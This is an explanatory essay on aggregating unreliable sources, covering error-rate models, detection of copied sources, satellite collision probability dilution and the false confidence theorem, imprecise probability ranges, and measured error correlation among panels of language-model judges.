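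Using the error tables can reverse a majority vote. In an example from *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014), 20% of items belong to category 1 and 80% to category 2. Two annotators label an item 1 and a third labels it 2. The first two correctly label 75% and 65% of category 1 items, but they also give label 1 to 40% and 30% of category 2 items. The third correctly labels 80% of category 2 items and mislabels only 10% of category 1 items. Multiplying the prior by the probabilities of the three labels gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 for category 1 and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768 for category 2. The probability of category 1 is therefore only 11%.

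A source that gives the same mix of replies whatever the truth is has no effect on the result. A source that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, as long as most of the others are honest.

### Copies look like perfect sources

Now suppose that B copies every answer from A, while C works independently. All three are still 80% accurate. A and B always agree, so their average product is 1, while each has an average product of 0.36 with C. The formula gives A and B a score of √(1 × 0.36 / 0.36) = 1, or perfect accuracy. It gives C a score of √(0.36 × 0.36 / 1) = 0.36, or an accuracy of 68%, which is how often C agrees with the other two. The Dawid-Skene method reaches the same figures and stays there, because its first step takes a majority vote, which A and B always win, so they appear to make no mistakes.

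Partial copying also does a lot of damage:

| How B answers | Estimated accuracy of A and B | Estimated accuracy of C | Stated confidence when A and B outvote C | How often A and B are then right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Copies A half the time | 91% | 72% | 98% | 60% |
| Always copies A | 100% | 68% | 100% | 50% |

The last two columns show false confidence where the sources conflict. In the bottom row, the method assigns certainty to answers that are no more accurate than a coin toss. Adding more questions won't help, because it only makes the wrong estimates more precise.

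With three sources, half-copying can't be detected from the answers either. Three yes/no sources can produce eight patterns of answers, and because the proportions of these patterns must add up to 1, only seven are independent. The Dawid-Skene model also has seven unknowns: two error rates for each source and the share of questions whose answer is "yes". The model can therefore fit the data perfectly while being wrong, with no data left to test it. Adding an unknown for copying would bring the total to eight, one more than the number of independent proportions. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, note that such terms can leave too little information in the data for a unique estimate.

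With a fourth source, analysts can detect that the sources are not all independent, but they may blame the wrong ones. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 sets of results from four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. They fitted a model that assumed independence, then used a standard plot to look for pairs of tests that agreed more than the model predicted. The plot flagged the dependent pair 12% of the time and the two independent tests 65%.

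The arithmetic suggests why. Suppose we add D, an independent source that is also 80% accurate. After accepting A and B as perfect, the method gives C and D a score of 0.36 each, so it predicts that their product will average 0.36 × 0.36 = 0.13. The actual average is 0.36, so C and D, the two independent sources, appear to be the ones copying.

*Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2021) suggests a simple correction for cases with many sources and little copying. Each group of three sources that includes A gives an estimate of A's accuracy, and the correction takes the median of these estimates. If there are six sources and A is one of a copied pair, only 4 of A's 10 groups contain its copy, and the median is correct. If A is one of three sources that are copies of each other, 7 of the 10 groups are affected, and A appears perfect again. In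 a test on real data, the correction raised the quality score of the combined answers from 64.8 to 68.1 (out of 100). Using the same number of checked answers instead raised it to 71.8.

### Detecting copies from shared mistakes

When questions have many possible answers, shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, compare this to a teacher looking for cheating in a multiple-choice quiz. Two good students who work independently will share many right answers but are unlikely to share many wrong ones.

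Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, calculate how strongly two sources' answers indicate that one copied the other. Suppose sources are wrong 20% of the time, each question has 100 equally likely wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its answers. Two independent sources give the same wrong answer with probability 0.2 × 0.2 / 100 = 0.0004. If one copies from the other, the probability is about 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Each shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by about 400, while each shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.2, and each disagreement divides them by 5. On yes/no questions, a shared mistake multiplies the odds by only 4.2, because there is only one possible wrong answer.

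To use this we need to know which answers are mistakes, which in turn depends on knowing who copied. Dong and colleagues solve both problems together, in the same way as Dawid and Skene. They guess the answers, estimate the probability of copying for each pair, reduce the votes of likely copiers, and repeat. For instance, if one source has a 40% chance of depending on another, its vote counts as 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68.

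They tested the method on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookshops, which often disagreed about who had written a book. They compared the results with the covers of 100 books:

| Method | Correct author lists |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% |
| Weighting by estimated accuracy | 79% |
| Copy detection | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
| Both, with credit for similar spellings | 89% |

Weighting sources by accuracy helped here even without copy detection, but in simulations where 80% of the sources were copiers, it did worse than a plain majority vote. The copied sources agreed with each other, so the method gave them more weight.

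Colluding sources can also avoid detection by being right most of the time. In another simulation, four such sources could get one false answer accepted against 25 other sources. It took more than 700 to do the same for five answers, because each additional shared mistake is more evidence of copying. Independent sources can also share common mistakes. An out-of-date address may appear on many websites that have never copied from each other, so Dong and colleagues also developed versions that treat popular errors as weaker evidence of copying.

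### Hidden common causes

Sources can make the same mistakes because a common factor affects them all. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, give the example of schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. They cite a study of 89 people in Zambia in which a search for eggs in stool found 45 infected, while a test for the parasite's DNA found 79. Light infections are hard to detect, so several imperfect tests may all miss the same infected person.

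Language models that grade other models' answers have a similar problem, because they may all prefer long answers. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models each grader's score as a mixture of the answer's true quality, hidden influences that affect many graders, and direct links between particular graders. It first separates the direct links from the broad patterns. It then looks for distinct influences within those patterns and weights the graders by how strongly they respond to the one it identifies as quality. On a set of reviews of scientific papers, one of the other influences had a correlation of 0.49 with review length.

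CARE has to identify which of the influences on the graders is quality, and it normally assumes that quality is the strongest one they share. If the graders all cared more about length, CARE would report length as quality with high confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when the assumption is in doubt. If the ratio of length's influence to quality's were the same for every grader, the two would form a single pattern in the scores, and no amount of unchecked data could separate them.

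In tests on 12 public datasets, CARE reduced the average error by up to 26.8% compared with a majority vote. But on one dataset of human preferences, one of its two versions was right 69.5% of the time and the other 54.3%, compared with 62.6% for a majority vote. Dawid-Skene was also more accurate than a majority vote at recognising toxic comments (73.5% against 69.1%) but less accurate on a set of preferences between answers (55.1% against 70.1%). Without some correct answers, a user couldn't have known which method to choose. Better weighting also can't supply information that the sources lack. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that Dawid-Skene and accuracy weighting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that nine language models lost through shared errors.

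### What a checked sample can establish

The most dependable remedy is to find the correct answers to a random sample of the questions. If we check 100 questions in the copying example, we should find that A, B and C each got about 20 wrong. A and B will have made the same mistakes, while C will share only about 4 of them. The sample thus corrects the accuracy estimates and reveals the copying. Someone who used only the corrected accuracies would still count A's evidence twice.

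Small samples can easily miss dependence. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, studied panels of experts who had answered both the questions of interest and some questions with known answers. They tested whether experts tended to overestimate or underestimate the same quantities. They could reject independence in about half the panels, mostly those with many known answers. The other panels may have been just as dependent but had too few known answers to show it.

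Even a single accuracy figure is fairly uncertain. Passonneau and Carpenter say that a source with 80 correct answers out of 100 has a 95% interval of roughly 74% to 86%, but the usual formula gives 72% to 88%. Halving that margin takes four times as many checks. Koukounari and colleagues found that checking only some of the patients reduced bias in the estimates for all the tests, so an expensive check can be worthwhile even if there is only money to use it on a few people.

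When sources disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, so those questions are useful to check. (On yes/no questions, if two sources disagree 32% of the time, their error rates must add up to at least 32%.) But checking only disagreements would miss the mistakes that all the sources share, so some unanimous answers have to be checked too. The checks also need to be right. If we treat an imperfect test as the truth, we will count its mistakes against every source that disagrees with it. According to *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, treating an imperfect test as the truth is much worse than wrongly assuming that imperfect tests are independent.

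Ruling out rare failures takes far larger samples. If a source fails on a proportion p of questions, the chance of seeing no failures in n random checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of about 3/n for p. So 300 checks without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 checks without a failure.

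Shared failures are often rare, even when they are much more common than independence would imply. Suppose two sources are each wrong on 1% of questions. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1 question in 10,000. If a common cause makes that ten times more likely, both will be wrong on 1 in 1,000. A sample of 1,000 checks would contain no shared failures 90% of the time if the errors are independent, and 37% of the time if they have the common cause. Finding no shared failures is therefore only about 2.5 times as likely with independent sources as with sources that fail together ten times as often.

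## Should the combined judgment be a single probability?

Even when we know how reliable the sources are, a single combined probability can hide the evidence behind it. A 50% chance of meningitis may come from the records of 1,000 similar patients, from two doctors who contradict each other, or from no evidence at all, and the right next step depends on which. If nobody has examined the patient, someone should do so. If the doctors disagree, someone should ask them why. If the figure comes from the 1,000 records, a few more will barely change it.

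### How worse data make satellites look safer

Two objects in orbit collide if they pass closer than their combined radius, R. Operators estimate the miss distance from tracking data. In the simplest case, the estimate has the same normal error, σ, in both directions of the plane in which the objects pass each other. If the best estimate is a direct hit, the standard formula gives:

collision probability = 1 − e^(−R²/2σ²)

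Many operators consider moving a satellite when this probability exceeds 1 in 10,000. For a combined radius of 10 m, the results are:

| Position error (σ) | Collision probability if the estimate is a direct hit | Share of real direct hits that stay below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 39% | 0.004% |
| 100 m | 0.5% | 2% |
| 1,000 m | 0.005% | 100% |

The probability falls because the collision zone stays the same size while the estimate spreads over a larger area. Engineers call this probability dilution. With an error of 1,000 m, no estimate can give a collision probability above 0.005%, so the probability would never reach the threshold even for two objects heading straight for each other. Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, simulated 10,000 estimates for the middle row and also found that 2% fell below the threshold.

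When the best estimate is a miss, the probability of a hit first rises and then falls as the error in the estimate grows, so a low probability can come from very good or very bad data. For an estimated miss of 50 m, the probability is about 0.001% with an error of 10 m, 1.5% with 35 m and 0.005% with 1,000 m.

### The false confidence theorem

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) argue in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* that dilution is a symptom of a general defect, which they call false confidence. A method has this defect if, for every pair of percentages below 100, such as 99% and 95%, there is some false claim to which it gives a probability of at least 99% in at least 95% of possible data sets. They prove that practically every method that describes an unknown quantity by a continuous probability distribution has this defect, whatever the prior and however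 much data there is.

An altimeter illustrates the proof. Suppose its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 m, and we start with a flat prior, which treats all heights as equally likely. The resulting probability density never exceeds 0.004 per metre, so a 2 m band around the true height never gets more than 0.8% of the probability. The claim that the craft is outside this band is false, but it gets a probability of at least 99.2% whatever the altimeter reads. A narrower band would raise that figure.

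*Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) explains the effect as an accumulation of small probabilities. A false claim can cover a great many possibilities, and the data don't completely rule out any of them. Because probabilities must total 100%, a vague estimate that lowers the probability of "collision" raises the probability of "no collision" by the same amount.

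The theorem proves that such claims exist, but they may not be claims anyone cares about. Choosing that 2 m band, for example, requires knowing the true height. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, looked for cases that matter and found the worst ones in questions about a non-linear combination of several unknowns, such as a ratio. In one example, the true ratio of two averages is 10. With 100 observations of each, the Bayesian result gave the range from 6 to 14 a probability of at most 5% in over 80% of simulated data sets. The data were very weak, however, because the true averages were 0.1 and 0.01 and each estimate had a standard error of 0.1.

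The distance between two satellites is also a non-linear combination, and operators ask about collisions every day. *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (2024) gives a sufficient condition for false confidence that covers claims whose opposite is a convex region (one without dents or holes). This includes the claim "no collision", because the region representing a collision is a disc.

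### Is the low probability wrong?

A Bayesian can reply that the theorem is about how often the method would call a collision course safe, whereas the operator has an estimate and wants to know how often encounters with such an estimate end in a collision. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*, compare the operator's situation to knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large car park. The cars probably aren't next to each other.

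A calculation supports this reply. Carpenter and colleagues put the prior chance of a hit in a typical encounter at around one in a million. For a combined radius of 10 m, that corresponds to true positions spread evenly over a circle with a radius of 10 km. Among encounters in which the estimate is a direct hit with an error of 1,000 m, 1 in 20,000 will end in a collision, which matches the stated 0.005%. The probability is therefore calibrated, even though the operator would have dismissed all of those collisions as unlikely.

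Worse data also don't lower the risk on average. Across all encounters, the mean collision probability is one in a million whatever the position error. Better data concentrate that probability on a few encounters instead of spreading it thinly over many. So a method can have false confidence in the theorem's sense without being more certain than the evidence warrants. Balch and colleagues go too far when they conclude that on probabilities of this kind "the frequentists are right and the Bayesians are wrong".

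According to the same reply, the size of the possible loss should decide what to do about a low probability. If a collision costs as much as 10,000 manoeuvres, then at 0.005% the expected loss from staying put is half the cost of a manoeuvre, so the operator should stay put. If it costs as much as 100,000, the expected loss is five times the cost of a manoeuvre, so the operator should move. Hejduk and colleagues add that about 95% of the debris large enough to destroy a satellite is too small to track, so operators already accept much of the risk.

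All this depends on the prior. The standard formula contains a flat prior over an infinite plane, which most users never see. Direct checks are almost impossible, because Carpenter and colleagues count only one collision, in 2009, as a missed detection. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, offer an indirect check. Using records from 2021 to 2024, they calculated how much of the total collision probability three satellites would avoid by manoeuvring at the 1-in-10,000 threshold a day ahead. They then calculated, from the tracking errors and object sizes alone, what share of direct hits would reach the threshold:

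| Satellite | Risk avoided, according to the collision probabilities | Share of direct hits detected |
|---|---|---|
| Terra | 91% | 71% |
| Fermi | 46% | 39% |
| NOAA 20 | 67% | 70% |

If the flat prior matched reality, the two columns should agree on average. They are fairly close for two of the satellites. Terra's gap may be partly chance, because a few risky encounters can dominate the middle column. For another satellite, ICESat-2, the collision probabilities added up to much more than a standard debris model predicted. Nobody has shown that the flat prior is adequate, though it might be.

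Even with the right prior, the probability alone doesn't show whether to collect more data. An estimated miss distance of 0 m with an error of 1,000 m and one of 47 m with an error of 10 m both give a probability of roughly 0.005%. A further radar reading that pointed to a direct hit, with an error of 100 m, would raise the first probability to 0.5% but hardly change the second. An operator who sees only "0.005%" can't tell which encounter to spend radar time on.

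### Reporting a range

One way to show the difference is to report a lower and an upper probability. Belief and plausibility are one version of this. The statistician Ryan Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, derives another from how well the data fit each possible answer. (He helped to prove the false confidence theorem, and is not the Martin who proposed the measure of conflict described earlier.) Carpenter and colleagues describe the corresponding calculation for satellites, which takes the collision position that fits the estimate best. If the estimated miss distance D is larger than R, the lower probability of a collision is zero, and:

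upper collision probability = e^(−(D − R)²/2σ²)

For an estimated miss of 50 m, the upper probability is 0.03% with an error of 10 m and 99.9% with an error of 1,000 m. The 99.9% means that the data provide almost no evidence against a collision, not that one is likely. Imprecise data now widen the range instead of making the satellites look safe. Martin proves that a false claim will get a lower probability above 95% in at most 5% of data sets, with corresponding limits at other levels.

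A single distribution can also give such a guarantee. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, calibrate one for the miss distance itself. In their example, the objects collide if they pass within 2 units of each other, and the estimated miss distance is 5 with an error of 2.5. The flat prior gives a 95% probability of a miss, while their method gives 78%.

These guarantees require action on many more encounters. Hejduk and colleagues examined encounters of 12 NASA satellites in which large errors had diluted the collision probabilities. A day ahead, 33 encounters had probabilities above the usual threshold. A rule that called for action whenever the 95% error region touched the collision zone would have flagged 335. Morris and colleagues cite a preliminary estimate that acting whenever a p-value similar to this upper probability exceeds 1 in 10,000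 would require about eight times as many manoeuvres as the current rule. A threshold of 10% would still detect more of the collisions than the current rule does.

Martin's method also assumes that we know nothing beforehand, which he considers uncommon in practice. Satellite operators, for example, know that collisions are rare. The blog post *The general problem I have with noninformatively-derived Bayesian probabilities is that they…* (2015) recommends using real prior information to set bounds on the answer. An estimated direct hit with an error of 1,000 m multiplies the odds of a collision by about 50. If the prior chance is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000, the collision probability is then between 0.0005% and 0.05%. The threshold of 0.01% lies inside that range, so the operator's decision depends on the prior.

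Sets of probabilities can also show a conflict between sources. Elkin and Pettigrew describe a form of pooling in which opinions of 20% and 40% become the range from 20% to 40%. For Zadeh's patient, it gives:

| Condition | Dr A | Dr B | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 99% | 0% | 49.5% | 0–99% |
| Concussion | 0% | 99% | 49.5% | 0–99% |
| Tumour | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The averages would be the same if both doctors had said 49.5%, 49.5% and 1%, but the ranges would be different. The whole set is worth keeping, not just the ranges for single conditions, because both doctors give "meningitis or concussion" a probability of 99%, which can't be worked out from two ranges of 0–99%.

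The range for a tumour has no width, which is misleading. If the doctors had separate evidence and a suitable prior, the correct probability was about 20%. The set covers only the doctors' own opinions, so it can leave out the probability their combined evidence implies. We could allow each doctor a 20% chance of being mistaken, and assume nothing about the true condition in that case. The range then becomes 0.8% to 20.8%. With a 10% chance, it is 0.9% to 10.9%, which again leaves out the 20%.

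### Choosing an action from a range

With a single probability for each condition, a doctor can pick the treatment with the highest expected benefit. With a set of probabilities, there may be no such treatment. Suppose that antibiotics have a benefit of 100 if the patient has meningitis, rest has a benefit of 100 if it is concussion, and a mixed treatment has a benefit of 40 in either case. Nothing helps with a tumour. The expected benefits are:

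| Treatment | Using Dr A's probabilities | Using Dr B's probabilities | Using the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | 99 | 0 | 49.5 |
| Rest | 0 | 99 | 49.5 |
| Mixed | 39.6 | 39.6 | 39.6 |

The maximin rule picks the treatment with the highest worst-case expected benefit, which here is the mixed treatment. E-admissibility keeps every treatment that is best under at least one distribution in the set, which leaves antibiotics and rest but excludes the mixed treatment. Maximality is more lenient and keeps all three, because it drops a treatment only if a single alternative beats it under every distribution.

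E-admissibility and maximality can therefore leave a doctor undecided between opposite treatments. If there is time, that is a good reason to order another test, but in an emergency the doctor needs a further rule to choose between them. Maximin usually gives an answer, but bases it on the most pessimistic opinion. An operator who used it with an upper collision probability of 99.9% would move the satellite, even though nearly all such encounters are harmless.

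The result can also depend on whether the set contains only the doctors' opinions or also the averages between them. If the mixed treatment had a benefit of 60, it would be best under the plain average but not under either doctor's probabilities, so E-admissibility would keep it only if the set included the averages.

### When learning widens the range

Evidence can make a range wider, whatever the evidence turns out to be. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and a witness reports the result. All we know about the witness is that their accuracy is between 10% and 90%. Before the report, the probability of heads is exactly 50%. If the witness says "heads", it equals the witness's accuracy, so the range is 10% to 90%. If the witness says "tails", it is one minus the accuracy, and the range is again 10% to 90%. Philosophers call this dilation. (It is unrelated to probability dilution.)

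Dilation can make people avoid information. Before the report, a bet that wins 11 on heads and loses 10 on tails has an expected value of 0.5. After either report, its worst expected value is 0.1 × 11 − 0.9 × 10 = −7.9. Someone who uses maximin would accept the bet before the report and refuse it afterwards, so they might pay not to hear the witness. They can avoid this by choosing a plan in advance, because taking the bet whatever the witness says has an expected value of 0.5 at every level of accuracy.

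The wide range still fairly describes what we know about this toss after the report. It reflects the witness's unknown accuracy, which didn't matter before. So a wider range isn't always a reason to think the evidence has become worse or the earlier decision was wrong.

Very wide ranges have the opposite problem, because they may never narrow. If the prior probability that a craft is low can be anything from 0 to 100%, Bayes' theorem leaves it at 0 to 100% after any number of uncertain readings. With a prior range of 1% to 99%, two "low" readings, each with a likelihood ratio of 19, raise the lower end to 78%. Had the range started at 0.1%, the same readings would raise the lower end to only 27%, and it is hard to justify choosing one starting point over the other.

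A range from the lowest opinion to the highest also can't show how the opinions are distributed. If 99 doctors say 90% and one says 10%, the range is 10% to 90%, the same as if only one doctor had given each figure. Adding a doctor who knows nothing and answers "0 to 100%" would widen the combined range to 0 to 100%, whatever the others said.

### What to report besides the estimate

A range is therefore best given alongside a central estimate, with a note saying whether it covers the spread of opinions, the plausible priors or the possible errors of the sources. The reader also needs each source's separate answer and what is known about the evidence the sources share, because neither the estimate nor the range contains these. The report should also name any new evidence that could change the decision.

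For Zadeh's patient, a useful report would give the averages and the ranges, and say that each doctor rules out the other's diagnosis. It would add that a tumour could be much more likely than 1% if the doctors relied on different tests, and recommend finding out which tests they used before starting treatment. For the satellites, it would give the 0.005% probability of a collision, the estimated direct hit, the error of 1,000 m and the range of 0.0005% to 0.05%. It would also say that one more radar reading with an error of 100 m could raise the probability to 0.5%, fifty times the threshold for a manoeuvre.

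## How many independent opinions do several language models give?

A program can put one question to dozens of language models in seconds, and developers use such panels to answer questions and to judge other models' answers. The usual argument for these panels is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If jurors vote independently on a yes/no question and each is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% as the jury grows. When each juror is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a jury of three, 90% in a jury of nine and 98% in a jury of 25. If each juror is right less than half the time, the majority becomes less accurate as the jury grows. When each is right 40% of the time, the majority in a jury of nine is right only 27% of the time.

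*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared a single large language model as judge with a panel of smaller models from different families. Across six datasets, the panel did better at less than a seventh of the cost, and it showed less bias towards its own members' answers than the single judge showed towards its own. But a panel can beat one particular judge even if its members aren't independent. Later studies measured how independent the models are.

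### Nine judges, two votes

Kohli had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, a judge picks the better of two hypotheses. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the most common label counted as correct.

To find out how well independent judges would have done, Kohli recorded how often each model made each kind of mistake on easy, medium and hard items. Kohli then simulated each judge's vote separately at those rates and took the majority.

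| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Prediction for independent judges | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |

The second column comes from the effective-number formula, using average correlations of 0.33 to 0.39 between the judges' errors. On MNLI, five judges give 1.96 effective votes on average, and adding four more raises that by only 0.22.

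Unanimity was much weaker evidence than it would have been from independent judges. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of these, while independent judges would have been right on almost all. Every judge was wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one in the simulation.

The 11% recovery mentioned earlier was the best case for improving how the judges' answers are combined. It came from the Dawid-Skene method, which gained 0.8 points on AlphaNLI. Weighting the judges by their known accuracy added 0.2 points on MNLI. A method that also used the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on a fourth dataset, but it lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI by 2.5 points, so Kohli leaves it out of the headline figure.

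Choosing models from different companies didn't help much either. Errors had an average correlation of 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number fell to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering also lowered it, from 2.18 to 1.94.

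Some of what counts as shared error here is probably reasonable disagreement. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer. But ambiguity can't be the main cause of the shared error, because the nine judges still gave only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

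Nine is also too high a benchmark. Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item and got between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. For any given item, the draws are independent, so they fall short of ten only because some items mislead more people than others. By this human benchmark, the models still lose about half of the independence they could have had. All of these results come from short classification tasks. Models that judge essays or code might share fewer errors or more.

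Adding judges doesn't solve the problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on items from the same three sources and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. They point out that the number depends on what the panel is for. The 32 models estimated how 100 people would split over an item as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people did. They project that an unlimited number of similar models would match at most four people.

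### Why different models make the same mistakes

The pattern also appears in other datasets. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models, most of them through their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, the figures were 42% and 13%.

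Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Using better models may therefore not make a better panel, because each new member may be more accurate but also more likely to make the same mistakes as the others.

Shared mistakes also distort the scores that models give each other. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions, the model it grades is right on 60%, and both are wrong on 15%. The judge marks an answer correct when it matches the judge's own answer. Both are right on 55% of questions. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the judge accepts another 9%, and the weaker model scores 64%. If each instead chose at random from three wrong answers, the judge would accept only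 another 5%, and the score would be 60%, the weaker model's true accuracy. Kim and colleagues found this kind of inflation across their judges, especially for models from the judge's own company.

In another test, 20 models rated how well applicants fitted a job. Each simulated employer used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen applicants at random. Some of the difference is justified, since unsuitable applicants should fail everywhere, but a suitable applicant whom the models underrate can also be rejected by every employer.

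The most extreme figure comes from *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026), which collected daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks. In calm markets, when all three models gave a call on the same stock, they unanimously recommended buying 97% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.96, which makes the three models worth 1.03 independent voters. Models that always recommend buying will be right and wrong together however differently they reason, so this correlation reflects their shared tendency to recommend buying more than any similarity in their analysis. The data also cover only one market over nine months. Still, an investor who had seen one model's call would have learned almost nothing from the other two agreeing with it.

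### Questions that every model gets wrong

If every model on a panel is wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can be right. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses this simple fact to put a ceiling on all such methods:

highest possible accuracy = 1 − (share of questions that every model gets wrong)

The ceiling applies to votes, weighted votes and routers (programs that pick one model for each question), but not to methods that can produce an answer none of the models gave.

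The correlation between pairs of models can't reveal the ceiling. Suppose three models answer 100 yes/no questions. Each is wrong on 20, and any two are both wrong on 8. That is consistent with two very different panels:

| | All three wrong | Exactly two wrong | Exactly one wrong | Ceiling | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First panel | 8 | 0 | 36 | 92% | 92% |
| Second panel | 0 | 24 | 12 | 100% | 76% |

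In both panels, every pair of models has a correlation of 0.25, and the effective number is 2. Yet a vote improves on the 80% accuracy of a single model in the first panel and does worse than a single model in the second. The second panel also has the higher possible accuracy, because at least one model is always right, although correct answers are too often outvoted. An effective number is a useful warning, but it doesn't determine how accurate a vote will be.

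Chen measured the ceiling on a panel's accuracy by testing 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%, but even the low end is above the prediction. The gap was absent for pairs and grew with the number of models. Chen attributes it to a few problems that every model gets wrong. These problems have little effect on the correlation between any two models, but they keep a large panel's failure rate from falling below a minimum.

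The format of the question matters as well. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, there were none that every model missed. When Chen removed the options and asked 79 of the same questions in open form, every model missed 10. Guessing probably accounts for much of this. If 50 models guess among four options, one of them is almost sure to be right, but nobody can tell which. (A panel of five language models graded the open answers, so the 10 may include some shared mistakes by the graders.)

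*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, and a majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If fifteen people guessed at random, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75¹⁵, or 98.7%, of such questions. The models obviously know far more law than random guessers, but the 98.4% is not evidence of that, so Manrique and colleagues go too far when they conclude from it that the group "knows" the answer but that no vote can extract it.

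The few questions that nearly every model missed are not all evidence of shared ignorance. Two were about a document the models hadn't been given, one was about a recent court ruling, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

### Repeated samples, different models and different information

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. Whether a majority vote over repeated answers helps depends on whether the model's errors vary between attempts. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on yes/no questions. If it has an independent 60% chance of being right on each attempt at any question, a vote over many attempts will be right almost every time. If it always gets the same 60% of questions right, a vote over a thousand attempts will still be right only 60% of the time, and the attempts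 will be unanimous even when they are wrong.

Real models show both patterns. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) took votes over five copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. On arithmetic, accuracy rose from 81% for one copy to 99% for the vote, so most of the errors must have been slips that varied between copies. On medical questions it rose only from 78.7% to 79.4%, since a model that lacks a medical fact will usually still lack it when asked again.

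Asking different models can work better than sampling one model repeatedly, provided the models are about equally good. Chen compared three samples from the best model in a group with one answer each from three models of similar accuracy. The samples' errors had a correlation of 0.80, which gives 1.2 effective votes, while the models' errors had a correlation of 0.42, which gives 1.6. The mixed panel was 2.7 points more accurate on average. On mathematics, where the models' errors were more alike, its lead was 2.0 points, which could have been due to chance.

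Combining models of unequal ability usually gave worse results than using the best one alone. Chen formed every possible panel of three from 15 models and compared each panel's majority vote with the answers of its best member. On average, the vote was 2 points worse on easier questions and 10 points worse on hard ones, because two weak models can outvote a strong one.

Models given different information may provide independent evidence, even if the models are identical. But a vote can discard most of the panel's information. Suppose five copies of a model are all given one strong fact in favour of answer A, and each is also given a different, weaker clue in favour of B. Each copy votes for A, although the five clues together might outweigh the fact. The copies need to share their clues, just as the two nurses had to tell each other about the doses they had given.

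### Does discussion beat a vote?

Language models that discuss a question can share evidence and correct mistakes, but they can also copy each other. The fairest test of whether discussion helps is to compare its result with a vote on the answers the models gave beforehand.

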